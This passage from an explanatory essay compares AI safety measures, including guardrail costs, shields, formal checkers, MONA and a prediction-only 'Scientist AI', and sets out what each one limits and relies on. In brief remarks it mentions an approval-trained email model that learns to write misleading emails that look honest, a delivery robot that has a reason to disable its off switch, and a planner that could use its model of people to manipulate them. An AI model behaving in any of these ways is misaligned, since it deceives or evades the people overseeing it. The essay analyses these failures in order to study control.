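Several objections to tools also apply here. Anyone could add Tallinn's few lines of code that repeatedly ask for the best next action and carry it out. If Gwern is right that agents outcompete tools, companies will have a strong reason to do so. A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts, as with the patient who despairs at the program's answer. One remedy is to ask what would happen if nobody read the prediction, but that question may be less useful.

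Byrnes expects original science to require choosing intermediate goals and working towards them, which a system that only estimates probabilities might be unable to do. Defenders of such a system can answer that people could choose the goals while the system proposes theories and estimates which experiment would best distinguish between those theories.

### What each measure limits

The measures restrict different parts of a search, and each relies on something the search cannot supply for itself.

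| Measure | What it limits | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's guardrail costs | The score | Costs that describe the harm, and accurate forecasts |
| Constrained MPC | The candidates, to plans with low predicted harm | Accurate forecasts of harm |
| Fixed shield | Which movements the robot may execute | A correct model of the robot and its surroundings |
| Filter that tracks prediction errors | Execution | Errors that appear early enough to act on |
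| Restricted answer format | The candidates | Questions to which a short answer is harmless |
| Formal checker | Which candidates the search may accept | A correct statement of the task and its rules |
| MONA | The score and horizon during training | An overseer who can judge each step |
| Scientist AI | The score, by removing goals in the world, and execution | Users who do not turn it into an agent |

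A company could combine several of these measures by training its email model with MONA, restricting it to approved kinds of message, and having a person read each draft. The person would still need to recognise a misleading email, and a model trained for that person's approval might learn to write misleading emails that look honest.

The table does not include limits on what the world model covers. These limits make chess programs safe but are harder to use for systems that work around people. Leaving the off switch out of the delivery robot's model removed its reason to disable the switch, but leaving people out would also prevent it from predicting collisions with them. Any guardrail about people needs a model that represents them, and a planner with the wrong goal could use the same model to influence them.
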